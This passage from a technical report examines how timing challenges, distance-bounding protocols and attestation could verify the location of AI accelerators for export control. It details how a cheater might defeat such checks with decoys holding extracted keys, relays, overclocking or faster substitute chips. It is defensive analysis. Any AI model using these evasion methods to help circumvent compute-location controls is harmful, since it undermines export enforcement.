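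Ivanov and colleagues come closer to addressing the relay problem, which they call proxy attacks. They assume that the trusted verifier is in the same machine as the GPU and knows its exact configuration and clock speed, and that no faster GPU is available in that machine. To detect the use of a GPU in another machine, they propose adjusting the number of steps until the detection threshold is smaller than the network delay.

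This is the right principle, and it works against an equally fast helper that is far enough away. A faster helper is harder to exclude. One that finished the half-second checksum 10% sooner would save 49 milliseconds, enough for a relay of 4,900 kilometres. Shortening the checksum to 5 milliseconds would cut the saving to 0.5 milliseconds, enough for 50 kilometres.

### How much chips of one model differ

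A cheater may be able to find a faster accelerator of the same model, because individual chips run at different speeds. *ClusterBench* (2026) explains in a short review that small manufacturing differences change how fast each chip can run and how much current it leaks. The chip's power management turns these into differences in performance. Differences in cooling add to them, since a hot chip lowers its clock speed.

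In *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022) tested more than 90% of the GPUs in five large computing centres. Performance varied by 8% on average, and by up to 22%, among nominally identical GPUs in the same centre, and some outliers were 1.5 times slower than the median.

Newer data from Meta's data centres separates timing differences between chips from variation on a single chip. In *PRISM*, Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) timed matrix multiplications on more than 20,000 Nvidia GPUs of several generations, from the V100 to the H200. Times varied by 1.64% to 14.04% between GPUs, depending on the test, and by 0.98% to 6.46% when one typical GPU repeated the same multiplication 1,000 times.

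A single deadline for every chip of a model must allow for the slowest. Suppose the median chip takes 2.9 seconds to run the challenge and the slowest takes 1.5 times as long. The deadline would then be at least 4.35 seconds, and the owner of a median chip would have 1.45 seconds of slack.

A separate deadline for each chip avoids most of this, because slow chips tend to stay slow. *PAL* (2024), a study of how to schedule work on large clusters, found that the differences persist across days and times of day. *GEM* (2026) found that the same GPUs remained the fastest and the slowest as the size of the task changed. The verifier could therefore record each chip's normal run time and allow only for that chip's own variation. The manufacturer should take this measurement before the sale, because an owner who controlled the conditions could reduce the chip's clock speed during the measurement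 and make its deadline permanently too long.

Individual deadlines work best against a registered chip that has moved, because the same chip still does the computing. They are less effective against a substitute. If the registered chip is slow and the substitute finishes a 2.9-second challenge 8% sooner, the cheater gains 232 milliseconds, again enough time for a relay to anywhere on Earth. The verifier could treat a suspiciously early answer as a warning, but the decoy can hold the answer back until the expected time.

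The verifier also has to allow for occasional slow runs on honest chips. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) compared three separate launches of the same language-model workloads on small desktop systems. The typical variation was 0.4%, and only seven of 282 measurement points varied by more than 5%. In each of those seven, two launches agreed closely and the third was off by 9% to 19%. These were whole runs of language models, not timed challenges, but if honest chips behave similarly on challenges, the verifier should set a tight deadline and retry after a failure. A deadline long enough to cover rare slow runs would give every relay the same extra time.

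### Other ways to buy time for the relay link

Besides choosing a naturally fast chip, a cheater can speed up the computation. The longer the challenge, the more time a given percentage speedup saves, and the farther away the relayed chip can be. Cutting 10% from a 2.9-second challenge saves 290 milliseconds, which is more than any relay needs. Cutting 10% from a 24-millisecond challenge saves only 2.4 milliseconds, enough to relay over 240 kilometres.

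The simplest way for a cheater to make up the time lost to the relay is to run the answering chip faster. Overclocking does this by setting the clock above its normal speed, but good cooling may have a similar effect. Golden and colleagues saw clock speeds differ by 500 megahertz among A100s running the same multiplications. When they logged the causes of clock changes during repeated runs, temperature limits accounted for 76%. A cheater who keeps the answering chip cooler than a typical data centre would can therefore expect it to finish sooner. The verifier should measure the fastest speed that a well-cooled chip can sustain and calculate the slack from that, not from the average speed in the field.

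Better code can save much more time. Ivanov and colleagues wrote their checksum directly in the GPU's machine instructions and found it about 230% faster than the same program built with Nvidia's standard tools. If the verifier had based the deadline on the standard version, an opponent who rewrote the code would have had more than half of the run time to spare.

To defend against this, the verifier must find the fastest version first. The hand-written checksum used 99% of the A100's peak capacity, so faster instructions could save at most about 1%, or 5 milliseconds. That limit holds only if nobody finds a mathematical shortcut, and even 5 milliseconds corresponds to a relay distance of 500 kilometres. The researchers also noted that such close control of the chip was difficult because Nvidia publishes little about its machine instructions. The manufacturer's help would make it easier.

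A third possibility is a newer chip. Rounding offers some protection, because different GPU models round their results slightly differently. Monfared and colleagues propose using these small errors to identify the model. A newer accelerator would give a wrong answer unless it reproduced the older one's rounding, which would presumably take extra time. Exact whole-number arithmetic would make answers easier to verify but lose this protection, because every model would produce the same result.

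Finally, the cheater can divide the work among several accelerators. Proof of work is the worst choice here, because eight chips search eight times as fast as one. A single chain of squarings cannot be divided. With many parallel chains, extra chips help only until no chip is overloaded, since each chain must run from beginning to end. Matrix multiplication lies in between. Independent products are easy to split among chips, but if each product feeds the next, the chips must exchange large intermediate results.

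### The shortest useful challenge

These savings all come out of the run time, so they cannot exceed it. If the relay delay is longer than the run time plus the allowance for slow honest runs, a relayed answer arrives too late even if the answering accelerator computes it instantly. The designer therefore has a strong reason to prefer a short challenge, but it must still be long enough to distinguish a full accelerator from a cheaper device at the approved site.

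Memory is a good basis for that distinction, because large, fast memory is expensive and AI work depends on it. The usual specification for the SXM version of the H100, the one built for large servers, is 80 gigabytes of memory with a nominal bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. Reading all of it once takes:

80 GB ÷ 3,350 GB per second ≈ 0.024 seconds, or 24 ms

A slack of 1% would be 0.24 milliseconds, enough to hide a relay over about 24 kilometres of fibre, or 36 kilometres at the speed of light in a vacuum. The designer should use the bandwidth measured on the exact version of the H100, since versions differ. Monfared and colleagues ran their memory tests on a version with 96 gigabytes.

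The assumed 1% variation in run time matches the steadiest of Golden and colleagues' repeated multiplications on one GPU. The least steady varied by 6.46%, which would raise the hidden distance to about 155 kilometres, more than the distance from Gdansk to Kaliningrad. A challenge limited by memory may vary less than these figures suggest. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025), summarising Sinha and colleagues' work, notes that performance varied more in applications that depended more on arithmetic, because power management changes the clock speed.

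The 24 milliseconds is a minimum, however. Monfared and colleagues' test on 60 gigabytes took at least about 200 milliseconds, although reading that much data at the nominal bandwidth would take only about 18. Hashing probably accounts for most of the difference. A simpler checksum would run closer to the speed of the memory, but cryptographers would have to confirm that it has no shortcuts. The stored data must also be random, because if the chip could generate it from a short seed, a device with little memory might recreate each piece when needed.

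For a chip registered in Singapore, a run time of 24 milliseconds is just short enough to rule out a relay from Shenzhen over ordinary fibre. The relay adds at least 26 milliseconds, so no accelerator in Shenzhen, however fast, could answer in time as long as the allowance for honest chips stays below about 2 milliseconds, or 8% of the run time. If the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the relay would add only 17 milliseconds, and a cheater would have to finish the reading in about 7 milliseconds instead of 24. A server with eight H100s could do this, because each chip could read an eighth of the data in 3 milliseconds.

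For Gdansk, a run time of 24 milliseconds is too long to rule out faster hardware. The check exposes a relay from Kaliningrad only if the slack stays below 1 millisecond, or about 4% of the run time. If the relayed signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit is less than 3%. The check might catch a moved chip running at its normal speed, but a substitute that finishes 5% sooner would pass.

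A test of arithmetic alone can be much shorter. Multiplying two matrices of 8,192 rows and columns takes about 1.1 trillion operations. An H100 has a nominal speed of roughly 1,000 trillion such operations per second at 16-bit precision, so it would need about 1.1 milliseconds. A slack of 1% would hide a relay of only 1.1 kilometres. To make up for the relay from Kaliningrad, an answering accelerator would have to finish in about a tenth of a millisecond, about eleven times as fast as the H100. Sharing the work among eight chips would not quite be enough, even if they lost no time exchanging data.

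The two tests compare as follows:

| | Reading all 80 GB | Arithmetic alone |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest run time on an H100 | 24 ms | about 1.1 ms |
| Distance hidden by 1% slack, in fibre | 24 km | 1.1 km |
| Distance gained by finishing 10% sooner, in fibre | 240 km | 11 km |
| Lateness of a chip with half the relevant speed | 24 ms | 1.1 ms |
| Tests for large memory | yes | no |

The last two rows show the drawback of the shorter test. An answer from a cheaper chip at the site, with half the H100's arithmetic speed, would be only 1.1 milliseconds late, and small variations in the network could hide that. A chip with full arithmetic speed but little memory would pass. At this scale, variation in the time needed to start the computation and move the result to the network also matters, since 0.1 milliseconds hides another 10 kilometres of distance.

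To combine the strengths of the two tests, a single challenge would have to demand both within one short deadline or, if longer, consist of many short rounds, each with its own deadline. If the tests ran separately, a decoy with a fast but cheap graphics card could answer the arithmetic test itself and relay the memory test.

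## Deciding whether a distance-bounding protocol helps

Even when the computation takes only about 1 millisecond, the verifier has to detect delays of a fraction of a millisecond. Engineers who protect access cards and payment cards against relays measure delays of a few billionths of a second. They use distance-bounding protocols, in which a device shows that it is close to the verifier by answering a series of one-bit questions almost instantly. The designer of a chip check may wonder whether such a protocol could replace or strengthen the performance challenge.

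*Security of Distance-Bounding* (Avoine, Bingöl and colleagues, 2017) traces the idea of a relay to a puzzle from 1976. A person who cannot play chess challenges two grandmasters by post and passes each one's moves to the other, and so either beats one of them or draws with both. A decoy does much the same when it returns an accelerator's work that it could not have done itself.

### One-bit questions followed by a signature

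Brands and Chaum (1994), in *Distance-Bounding Protocols*, gave the first concrete design. The device that has to show it is near is called the prover. In the version for provers that the verifier does not trust, the exchange runs as follows:

1. The prover chooses a string of secret random bits and sends the verifier a hash of them. The hash commits the prover to those bits without revealing them.
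2. The verifier sends one random bit and starts a clock.
3. The prover compares that bit with its next secret bit and replies at once: 0 if the two are equal, 1 if they differ.
4. The verifier stops the clock. The two repeat the exchange until they have used every secret bit.
5. The prover reveals the secret bits and signs the record of questions and replies with its key.
6. The verifier checks the hash, the signature, the replies and the times.

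Each reply depends on the question, so the prover can't reply before the question arrives except by guessing. The hash stops a prover from sending random replies early and then inventing secret bits to match them. The signature ties the replies to the holder of the key. An outsider without the key could question the real prover in advance, but would have to guess every question the verifier will ask, and the signature would expose any wrong guess.

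The verifier turns the measured time t into a maximum distance d, where c is the speed of light:

d = c × (t − processing time) ÷ 2

Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. Because the signal has to go out and back, each nanosecond of unexplained delay adds 15 centimetres to the prover's possible distance. Suppose a reply takes 100 nanoseconds and the verifier allows 20 for processing. The verifier would conclude that the prover is at most 12 metres away. But if a cheating prover's hardware needs only 5 nanoseconds, the prover could be 14.25 metres away.

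The same formula applies to the performance challenge, with the run time as the processing time. An error of 1% in a 2.9-second run time is 29 milliseconds, long enough for a signal at the speed of light to travel 4,350 kilometres each way. Distance bounding is precise because its processing time is so short that errors in it barely change the distance estimate.

### Doing the slow work in advance

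A cheap contactless card may need several milliseconds for a cryptographic calculation, but the timing can tolerate errors of only tens of nanoseconds. *An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol* (Hancke and Kuhn, 2005) therefore moves all the cryptography before timing starts.

The card and the verifier share a secret key. The verifier first sends a fresh random number, and both use it with the key to calculate the same two rows of bits. The card loads these into two registers, which are small stores on its chip. In each timed round, the verifier sends a 0 or a 1, and the card returns the next bit from the first register for a 0 or from the second for a 1. It then discards the next bit from the other register. The card can answer almost immediately because it only looks up one bit.

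A relay attacker who does not have the key can question the card early, before the verifier has asked anything. Half the time the attacker guesses the verifier's bit correctly and obtains the right reply. The other half, the card has discarded the right reply and the attacker has to guess it, again with an even chance. The chance of success is 3/4 per round and (3/4)ⁿ over n rounds. For 32 rounds:

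(3/4)³² ≈ 0.0001, or about 1 in 10,000

An attacker has an even chance of passing each round of the Brands and Chaum protocol, so the chance of passing all 32 rounds is about 1 in 4.3 billion. Hancke and Kuhn accepted weaker protection per round because their protocol needs no signature at the end and copes better with a noisy radio link. But tolerating noise also helps the attacker, whose chance against their protocol rises to about 1 in 150 if the verifier accepts up to two wrong bits in 32 rounds.

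These odds apply only to an attacker without the key. A device with the key fills both registers correctly and gets every round right.

### A working version for payment cards

In *Keep Your Enemies Close* (2007), Drimer and Murdoch implemented the Hancke and Kuhn protocol in hardware. They had first shown that a relay worked against British payment cards. Using a counterfeit card and a counterfeit terminal connected through two laptops, they completed a real purchase with the consent of the shop and the cardholder.

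To detect such relays, Drimer and Murdoch built the timing circuits of both card and terminal on one programmable chip. They used cables of 0.3, 1 and 2 metres to represent the distance between the two. The terminal's side ran at 200 megahertz, so each clock tick lasted 5 nanoseconds. Light travels 1.5 metres in that time, which they give as the resolution. Because the signal has to travel out and back, this corresponds to 75 centimetres of separation.

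The real limit was looser, because an attacker with better electronics could read each bit sooner and send each reply later than the design expected. Drimer and Murdoch calculated that even with every such trick, and signals travelling at the speed of light, an attacker would have to be within about 6 metres. Their registers held 64 bits, which reduced the chance of guessing correctly to roughly 1 in 100 million.

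Together, the circuits took up less than 0.5% of the programmable chip. A card would need two registers, some control logic and a few new commands, and could keep its slow clock of 1 to 5 megahertz. The terminal would need a high-quality oscillator and fast timing circuits.

An accelerator could easily accommodate logic of this size, but it would also need a suitable connection. The prototype timed single bits on a dedicated wire. Hancke (2010) warns that delays in conventional communication channels can conceal an attack. Even an ordinary contactless card link is too slow, with a resolution of about a kilometre according to Hancke and Kuhn. A message to a data-centre chip passes through network cards, switches and an operating system before reaching the accelerator. To get a bound of a few metres, the verifier would need its own timing device wired to the chip, and manufacturers would have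 to design the chip to respond to it.

### Comparing the decoy with the standard frauds

Researchers test distance-bounding protocols against four standard frauds. All four have one thing in common that the decoy lacks.

| Attack | What happens | Is the key near the verifier? |
|---|---|---|
| Distance fraud | A distant key holder, acting alone, replies early to seem near | No |
| Mafia fraud | An outsider relays messages between the verifier and a distant, honest key holder | No |
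| Terrorist fraud | A distant key holder helps an accomplice near the verifier to pass, without giving away the key | No |
| Distance hijacking | A distant key holder takes credit for the fast replies of an honest device near the verifier | No |
| Decoy | A device at the approved site holds the key and forwards only the computation | Yes |

In **distance fraud**, a chip in Kaliningrad would answer before the question arrived. The decoy doesn't need to do this because it receives the question in Gdansk and answers from there.

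**Mafia fraud** looks most like the decoy's relay, since a device in the middle forwards messages. However, that device has no key and must fetch every reply from far away. A simple forwarding device in Gdansk is in the same position when the key is still inside the moved chip, and distance bounding would expose it.

In **distance hijacking**, a moved chip might sign the record in its own name after letting an honest chip in the same Gdansk data centre answer the timed rounds. A protocol can prevent this by making the timed replies depend on the signer's identity. This does not stop a decoy, because a decoy has the identity it claims.

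**Terrorist fraud** is the closest analogue to a relayed performance check because it involves a willing accomplice at the site. The Hancke and Kuhn protocol does not prevent it. The distant key holder can calculate both registers and send them to the accomplice before the timed rounds, and the accomplice can then answer. The accomplice passes once but does not learn the key, so cannot pass again without help.

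*Distance-Bounding Proof of Knowledge to Avoid Real-Time Attacks* describes a defence that ties the private key to the bits used in the timed rounds. In outline, the two possible replies in each round combine to reveal part of the key. The verifier sees only one of them, so it learns nothing about the key. An accomplice would need both to be sure of answering correctly, and could then work out the whole key. The defence therefore relies on the prover's reluctance to share the key, and the paper assumes that the prover "never discloses his valuable private key", even to help an accomplice.

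That threat does not deter the owner of a decoy, who has already put the key in the device at the site. Because the owner controls both the decoy and the moved chip, nobody can misuse the key against them. The key also only identifies the chip, so nobody could use it to spend the owner's money, as they could with a payment card's key.

### Why the protocol accepts a decoy

Suppose the verifier installs the best available timing hardware in Gdansk and uses distance bounding alongside a performance challenge. The decoy has the key, so it answers every timed bit correctly and at once. The verifier correctly concludes that the key is within 6 metres. The decoy then relays the performance challenge as before and signs the result with the same key. The protocol has worked correctly, but like a more precise ping, it has located only the decoy.

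Joining the two tests more tightly does not help by itself. The verifier could demand one signature over both, but the decoy would produce it. Running the timed rounds while the accelerator is computing would not help either, because the decoy is free to run them during that time. Filling the two registers with bits from the answer to the performance challenge is more promising, but the decoy could wait for the answer to arrive over the relay link, load the registers and then begin the timed rounds. The verifier could limit that wait, but this would be an ordinary performance-challenge deadline, with the same slack.

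Drimer and Murdoch say their protection assumes that extracting the secret from a card costs more than the fraud would earn. That assumption is more plausible for a payment card than for an accelerator that sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

If a designer does trust the key to stay in the chip, distance bounding improves somewhat on a signed ping because it takes the signature out of the timed part. With a signed ping, if the verifier allows 1 millisecond for signing but the chip can sign in 0.1 milliseconds, the chip could be 135 kilometres further away than it seems. Distance bounding avoids this error by timing one-bit replies instead. This would help only on a direct connection, because delays on the public internet can easily vary by more than a millisecond.

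### Making the fast reply need the accelerator

A distance-bounding protocol can rule out a decoy only if producing the fast reply requires the accelerator. But *Distance-Bounding Proof of Knowledge to Avoid Real-Time Attacks* explains that the timing works only if the prover does no real computation between question and answer.

In *Realization of RF Distance Bounding*, Rasmussen and Čapkun remove almost all the work from the reply. They rule out encryption, hashes and signatures as much too slow. Even comparing two bits takes too long over radio, because the prover must first convert the incoming signal into a 0 or a 1, which typically takes at least 50 nanoseconds, equivalent to 7.5 metres in the distance estimate. Their prototype reflects the incoming signal on one of two channels without first reading the question, and the choice of channel carries the prover's own secret bit. The reflection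 takes less than 1 nanosecond, which leaves an error of about 15 centimetres, and the circuit that does it needs no AI accelerator.

Hancke and Kuhn's method of working in advance fails here for a similar reason. Suppose an accelerator first calculates a large table of answers, and the verifier then asks for random entries with a strict time limit. Because the calculation is untimed, any accelerator of the right class could do it elsewhere and send the table to the decoy. The fast rounds would show only that a device at the site had enough storage for the table. In the original protocol, the preparation is safe because only the key holder can do it.

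The verifier must therefore choose the work when the clock starts, and the accelerator must do all of it before replying. The table shows how much work an H100 could do in a short reply time at its nominal speeds. The second column gives the worst case, in which a distant cheater obtains the answer with no computing time and the link runs at the speed of light in a vacuum.

| Time allowed for the reply | Greatest distance of the answering accelerator | Memory an H100 could read | Operations an H100 could perform |
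|---|---|---|---|
| 1 microsecond | 150 m | 3.35 MB | 1 billion |
| 10 microseconds | 1.5 km | 33.5 MB | 10 billion |
| 100 microseconds | 15 km | 335 MB | 100 billion |
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | 3.35 GB | 1 trillion |

The last two columns are upper limits, because an accelerator takes time to start work and return a result. Alpay and Alpay found that a B200 takes 278 clock cycles, or about 144 nanoseconds, to read from its own memory on the same die, and 15.5 nanoseconds longer to read across to the package's other die. If the verifier had to treat a single same-die read as unexplained delay, it would add about 22 metres to the bound. The 500-nanosecond delay between GPU and verifier in the test by Ivanov and colleagues would add 75 metres.

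Launching a new program on the accelerator usually takes longer than either. If we assume that launching it and moving the data in and out take 10 microseconds altogether, they account for 1.5 kilometres. A cheater could avoid most of this delay by keeping a program running on the accelerator, ready for the next question. The verifier should require honest chips to do the same, so that they save the same time.

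Delays of this size matter little for telling one country from another, but they rule out a reply within 1 microsecond. A limit of 10 microseconds would leave no time for computation. A limit of 100 microseconds would leave about nine tenths of the time, enough for some 90 billion operations. A small computer doing 1 trillion operations per second would need 90 milliseconds for these, so its reply would be noticeably late.

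A faster decoy is harder to exclude. A graphics card with a quarter of the H100's speed would finish the same work about 0.27 milliseconds late. A timing device wired to the machine could detect that delay, but a verifier connected over the internet might not. Small jobs also tend to leave part of a large accelerator idle, so its real advantage would probably be smaller than the nominal speeds suggest.

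A shorter version of Monfared and colleagues' memory residency test could be harder for a decoy to pass. With 80 gigabytes of random data already on the chip, the verifier might ask in each round for a checksum of 335 megabytes scattered unpredictably across that data. An ordinary server acting as the decoy could hold all 80 gigabytes, but if it read memory at a tenth of the H100's speed, it would need 1 millisecond where the H100 needs 0.1. Scattered reads are slower than continuous ones on any hardware, so the deadline would have to be based on measurements of the real chip.

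A longer task separates the accelerator from weaker hardware more clearly, but its run time also varies more, which makes the distance estimate less precise. If run times vary by 5%, a 100-microsecond reply varies by 5 microseconds, equivalent to 750 metres of distance. A reply that takes roughly 100 microseconds to 1 millisecond could perhaps include enough work to exclude a cheap device and still expose a relay from 100 kilometres away. These figures are calculated from nominal speeds, and only a trial on real accelerators could confirm them.

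Such a test would still accept a nearby substitute. An accelerator 5 kilometres away adds at least 33 microseconds of round-trip delay, so it would have to finish a 100-microsecond task about a third sooner. At 100 metres, the added delay is less than 1 microsecond, so the accelerator would have to finish less than 1 percent sooner.

### Recent proposals for AI hardware

Proposals from 2025 and 2026 deal with the extracted key in two ways. One is to make extraction harder. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes secure hardware for enforcing rules on AI chips, would measure a device's delay to a trusted landmark. The landmark could be another such device, and a very close one could give a very precise location. According to the paper, extra physical protection for the identity key would make the result much more trustworthy than checks on existing hardware.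 In effect, the measurement still locates the key, and the protection is meant to keep the key inside the device.

The other approach replaces the key with something that cannot leave the chip. Tee and Happel identify each GPU by a hardware fingerprint, a pattern of small timing differences left by manufacturing. The server sends a new seed each time, and the response depends on both the seed and the individual chip, so a cheater can't replay a recorded response. If nobody can simulate the chip quickly enough, which Tee and Happel say remains to be shown, the decoy can't produce the response itself and must send the question to the registered chip.

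This comes close to fixing distance bounding, because the timed reply depends on the registered accelerator itself. A substitute would give the wrong fingerprint, even from the next building. The remaining problem is the 2.9-second run time, which is long enough that timing could easily fail to reveal that the chip had been moved.

Alpay and Alpay also use a fingerprint, a map of how long each part of the GPU takes to reach different regions of memory. They write that it closes the gap that relays exploit. That is a fair claim about a substitute chip, but a registered chip that has moved still produces its own map, so the fingerprint doesn't reveal the move.

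Their location bound also comes from a separate measurement, the 0.79-millisecond reply from the host computer's network port. Measuring one full map of the B200 took about 2.5 seconds. A certificate containing both results shows that someone collected them together, but not that the GPU produced the quick reply.

A much faster fingerprint could join the two. The B200 map covers 148 processing units and 64 memory regions, or 9,472 combinations. At roughly 150 nanoseconds each, reading every combination once, one after another, would take about 1.4 milliseconds. A verifier might instead request a small random selection and get an answer in microseconds. However, a single reading may be too noisy to identify a chip, and because the map is stable, a cheater could record it in advance and have the decoy replay it. To prevent this, a fast fingerprint would have to depend on the verifier's request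 in a way that nobody could tabulate beforehand.

### Why more verifiers do not settle the matter

Chandran, Goyal and colleagues (2009) proved in *Position Based Cryptography* that, without extra assumptions, no keyless protocol lets several verifiers around the site prove its location against cheaters who work together.

A simple case shows why. Put one verifier at each end of a straight line and let the prover claim a position P between them. The western verifier sends a number x and the eastern verifier a number y, timed to reach P at the same moment. An honest prover combines them and sends the answer both ways. Now leave P empty, and put one cheating device between P and each verifier:

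1. The western device records x as it passes, and the eastern device records y. Each lets the signal continue to the other.
2. The western device receives y just after it has passed P. It already has x, so it calculates the answer and sends it west.
3. The eastern device does the same in the other direction.

Each device sends its answer exactly when an honest answer from P would have passed it, so both verifiers measure the correct timing for P even though no device is there.

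The general proof covers any number of verifiers and more complicated exchanges. It assumes that the cheaters can place devices around the claimed position, share everything they know and store whatever they receive. In *Position-Based Cryptography and Multiparty Communication Complexity*, Brody, Dziembowski and colleagues note that the attack uses as many devices as verifiers. They consider it unrealistic to assume that cheaters have fewer, because such devices are small and cheap.

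The result does not apply if a key stays inside one device, because the cheaters then cannot share everything. Extracting the key removes that protection. *What is position-based cryptography?* describes the cheaters in the proof as controlling all positions except the claimed one. A decoy does not need Chandran and colleagues' attack because it is at the claimed position, and even a perfect positioning protocol would correctly report that a device was there.

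Chandran and colleagues also found an exception, which applies when each verifier broadcasts a string of random data too long for the cheaters to store in full, and the strings arrive at P together. A prover at P can pick out the few bits it needs as they arrive. Cheaters elsewhere receive the strings at different times and can keep only part of what they would have to combine. Limiting the cheaters' storage in this way is called the bounded-storage model, and the paper uses a close variant called the bounded-retrieval model.

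According to Brody and colleagues, the security proof also assumes that a cheating device that receives several strings at once can process each one separately but can't calculate an arbitrary function of them all. They show that removing this assumption for the simplest protocols would solve a long-standing open problem in the theory of communication. They also offer ways around it, one of which treats a hash function as ideally random.

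The exception is unsuited to a chip check as designed, because its designers wanted the honest prover's work to be easy, and a decoy at the site could therefore do it too. The verifier would have to replace the easy calculation with one that needs a full accelerator and uses all of the incoming data. The decoy then couldn't calculate the answer itself, and if the data came fast enough, it couldn't pass everything on to an accelerator elsewhere.

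As with any large challenge, this works only if the data arrives faster than the cheater's relay link can carry it, and the accelerator limits how fast it can arrive. An H100 reads its own memory at a nominal 26.8 terabits per second, and its network connections are far slower. A cheater with a 25.6-terabit-per-second link, like the one Hong and colleagues tested, could forward almost any stream of data that the chip could take in.

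## Placing the clock near the chip and repeating the exchange

Distance-bounding protocols get their precision from two design choices that a performance challenge can copy, although the protocols themselves cannot expose a decoy. The clock is close to the device, which removes most of the network's variation from the measured time. The verifier also repeats a quick one-bit exchange many times, and a relay adds its round-trip delay to each one.

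### The cuckoo attack

Engineers have tried both ideas on other hardware, often to solve a problem with the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip in many ordinary computers. A TPM keeps a secret key and stores hashes of the software the computer loads. On request, it signs those hashes together with a fresh number so someone else can check what the computer is running.

In *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (2008), Parno pointed out that the signature doesn't show which computer the TPM is in. Malicious software on Alice's computer can pass her request to a TPM in the attacker's own machine. That TPM is genuine and signs a description of a clean machine, so Alice trusts her infected computer. Parno named this the cuckoo attack.

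The TPMs available then were too slow and inconsistent for timing to expose a relayed answer. Each signature took half a second or more, long enough for light to travel almost four times round the Earth, and the time varied considerably, both on a single TPM and between brands.

Parno also considered cutting off the infected computer's network during the check, but this fails too. An attacker who owns a TPM can extract its key and give it to the malicious software, which can then answer without a network. A decoy also holds an extracted key. But Alice asked only for a signature, while a performance challenge also requires work that the decoy cannot do, so a decoy with no network would fail. The verifier needs timing only because it can't disconnect a working data centre from outside.

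Parno concluded that Alice needs a secure channel to her own TPM. This could be a direct wire from a trusted device, or a copy of the TPM's public key from a source she trusts, such as the manufacturer's barcode on the case. If someone has extracted the private key, the public key no longer helps, and only the wire remains. Parno also assumed that Alice could vouch for the physical safety of her own computer. A verifier in export control can't do that, because the people with access to the machine are the ones under suspicion.

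### What a nearby clock removes

Moving the clock closer does not change the relay delay. It reduces the spread of honest times, and only the part of the spread that comes from the network. If the network and the run time vary independently, their spreads combine as follows:

total spread = √(network spread² + run-time spread²)

Suppose the connection from a landmark has a timing spread of 5 milliseconds and a connection inside the building has a spread of 0.05 milliseconds. For a 2.9-second challenge whose run time varies by 1%, moving the clock into the building reduces the total spread only from 29.4 milliseconds to 29.0. For a 24-millisecond challenge that also varies by 1%, the total falls from 5 milliseconds to about 0.25. A closer clock is therefore worth paying for only if the challenge is short and its run time is steady.

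Li, Hu and colleagues, in *Practical Analysis Framework for Software-based Attestation Scheme*, give a stricter condition, for a helper so fast that its computation takes no time at all. To pass every honest device, the deadline must be at least the run time plus the slowest honest RTT. To stop every relay, it must be less than the fastest RTT to the site plus the fastest relay delay. A deadline that does both exists only if:

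run time + (slowest RTT − fastest RTT) < fastest relay delay

They applied this to SCUBA, a scheme for checking the software in wireless sensors. Honest RTTs reached 51 milliseconds. The fastest trip took at most 22 milliseconds, both for the verifier and for a helper on the same wireless network. No deadline could work, even without counting the computation time of about 2.9 seconds, because it would have to be both at least 51 milliseconds and less than 44.

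For a relay between Gdansk and Kaliningrad, the right-hand side of the condition is 1 millisecond in fibre. If the RTT from a landmark varies by more than that, no challenge, however short, can meet the condition. With a clock in the building, a challenge of slightly less than 1 millisecond could meet it. Longer challenges can still expose a helper that is only slightly faster than the registered chip.

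### A clock inside the machine

Li, McCune and Perrig (2011), in *VIPER*, put the clock in the same computer as the device. They wanted to check that nobody had altered the software inside a network card. A card with altered software might ask a faster computer elsewhere for the right answer, which they call a proxy attack. Their test runs as follows:

1. The server's main processor sends the card a fresh number and starts counting its own clock cycles.
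2. The card uses the number to compute a checksum over its own program.
3. The card writes the result to memory that the main processor can read.
4. The main processor reads the result, stops counting and checks both the answer and the time.

They tried this on a gigabit network card in a rack server, with interruptions to the main processor switched off. The exchange took 1,375 nanoseconds without the checksum, and the checksum took another 827. Over 200 trials, the total of 2,202 nanoseconds had a standard deviation of only 4 nanoseconds.

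Sending the smallest permitted message to a helper and receiving one back over the card's gigabit link takes at least 1,152 nanoseconds, which is longer than the checksum takes. Even a helper that computed the answer instantly would therefore be 325 nanoseconds late, or about 80 standard deviations. The relay the researchers built between two computers joined by a cable was much slower, taking 43.7 microseconds to return an answer even with no computing time at the far end.

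The design makes relaying harder still by having the card keep 26 partial results but return only one, chosen by the verifier's next fresh number. That number arrives just before the card has to reply, so a helper cannot know in time which result the card will need. The helper therefore has to send back every result that has changed, over a slower connection than the one inside the server.

The researchers also test the fastest devices in a computer first and keep each one occupied until they have tested the rest, so that a fast device can't answer for a slow one.

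The margin was smaller in the full version of the test, which repeats the exchange 300 times in a row. To keep the card and the processor in step, each exchange needed twice as much checksum work, or about 1,650 nanoseconds. That is longer than the fastest possible relay over a gigabit link, so a perfect helper could have passed, although the relay that Li, Hu and colleagues built could not. They also found a weakness in the checksum. In the shorter version, each exchange leaves at least 23 of the card's storage registers unused, and malicious code might use them.

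Modern networks would remove part of the protection. At 400 gigabits per second, the two messages would take about 3 nanoseconds to transmit instead of 1,152. Li, Hu and colleagues list the deadline as 2,300 nanoseconds, so a helper that needed no computing time could answer in time from about 90 metres away over fibre. That would still be an excellent result for export control.

VIPER, however, assumes that the server's main processor can be trusted and that attackers do not alter the hardware, for instance by running it at a higher clock speed. A chip check cannot make either assumption, because the owner of an AI server controls its main processor and can alter any of the hardware inside.

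### A clock across an office network

A clock outside the machine can still be precise. In 2012 Kovah, Kallenberg and colleagues, in *New Results for Timing-Based Attestation*, reported tests on 31 identical desktop computers. A server timed each computer across ten network links, through six switches and three routers, as it ran a program that took about 110 milliseconds to compute a checksum over its own code. The researchers wanted to detect an attacker whose altered code slowed the program by 1.7%, or about 1.9 milliseconds.

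The standard deviation was 0.436 milliseconds on the least steady computer and 0.139 or less on the others. A deadline three standard deviations above the average would allow 0.42 milliseconds of slack on most of the computers, enough for 42 kilometres of fibre. Most of the unusually slow or fast results came from the program's run time rather than the network.

The researchers then set limits from about 200 measurements on one computer and applied them to the others. In the comparisons they print, up to 9 of 190 honest measurements fell outside the limits, but none of the computers had more than two in a row. A server that raised the alarm only after three in a row would have had no false alarms in this data.

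They also built a relay, with the helper on the same local network:

| Computer under test | Answering alone | With a 3 GHz desktop as helper |
|---|---|---|
| 3 GHz desktop | 109.9 ms | 111.5 ms |
| 2.4 GHz laptop | 128.3 ms | 111.3 ms |

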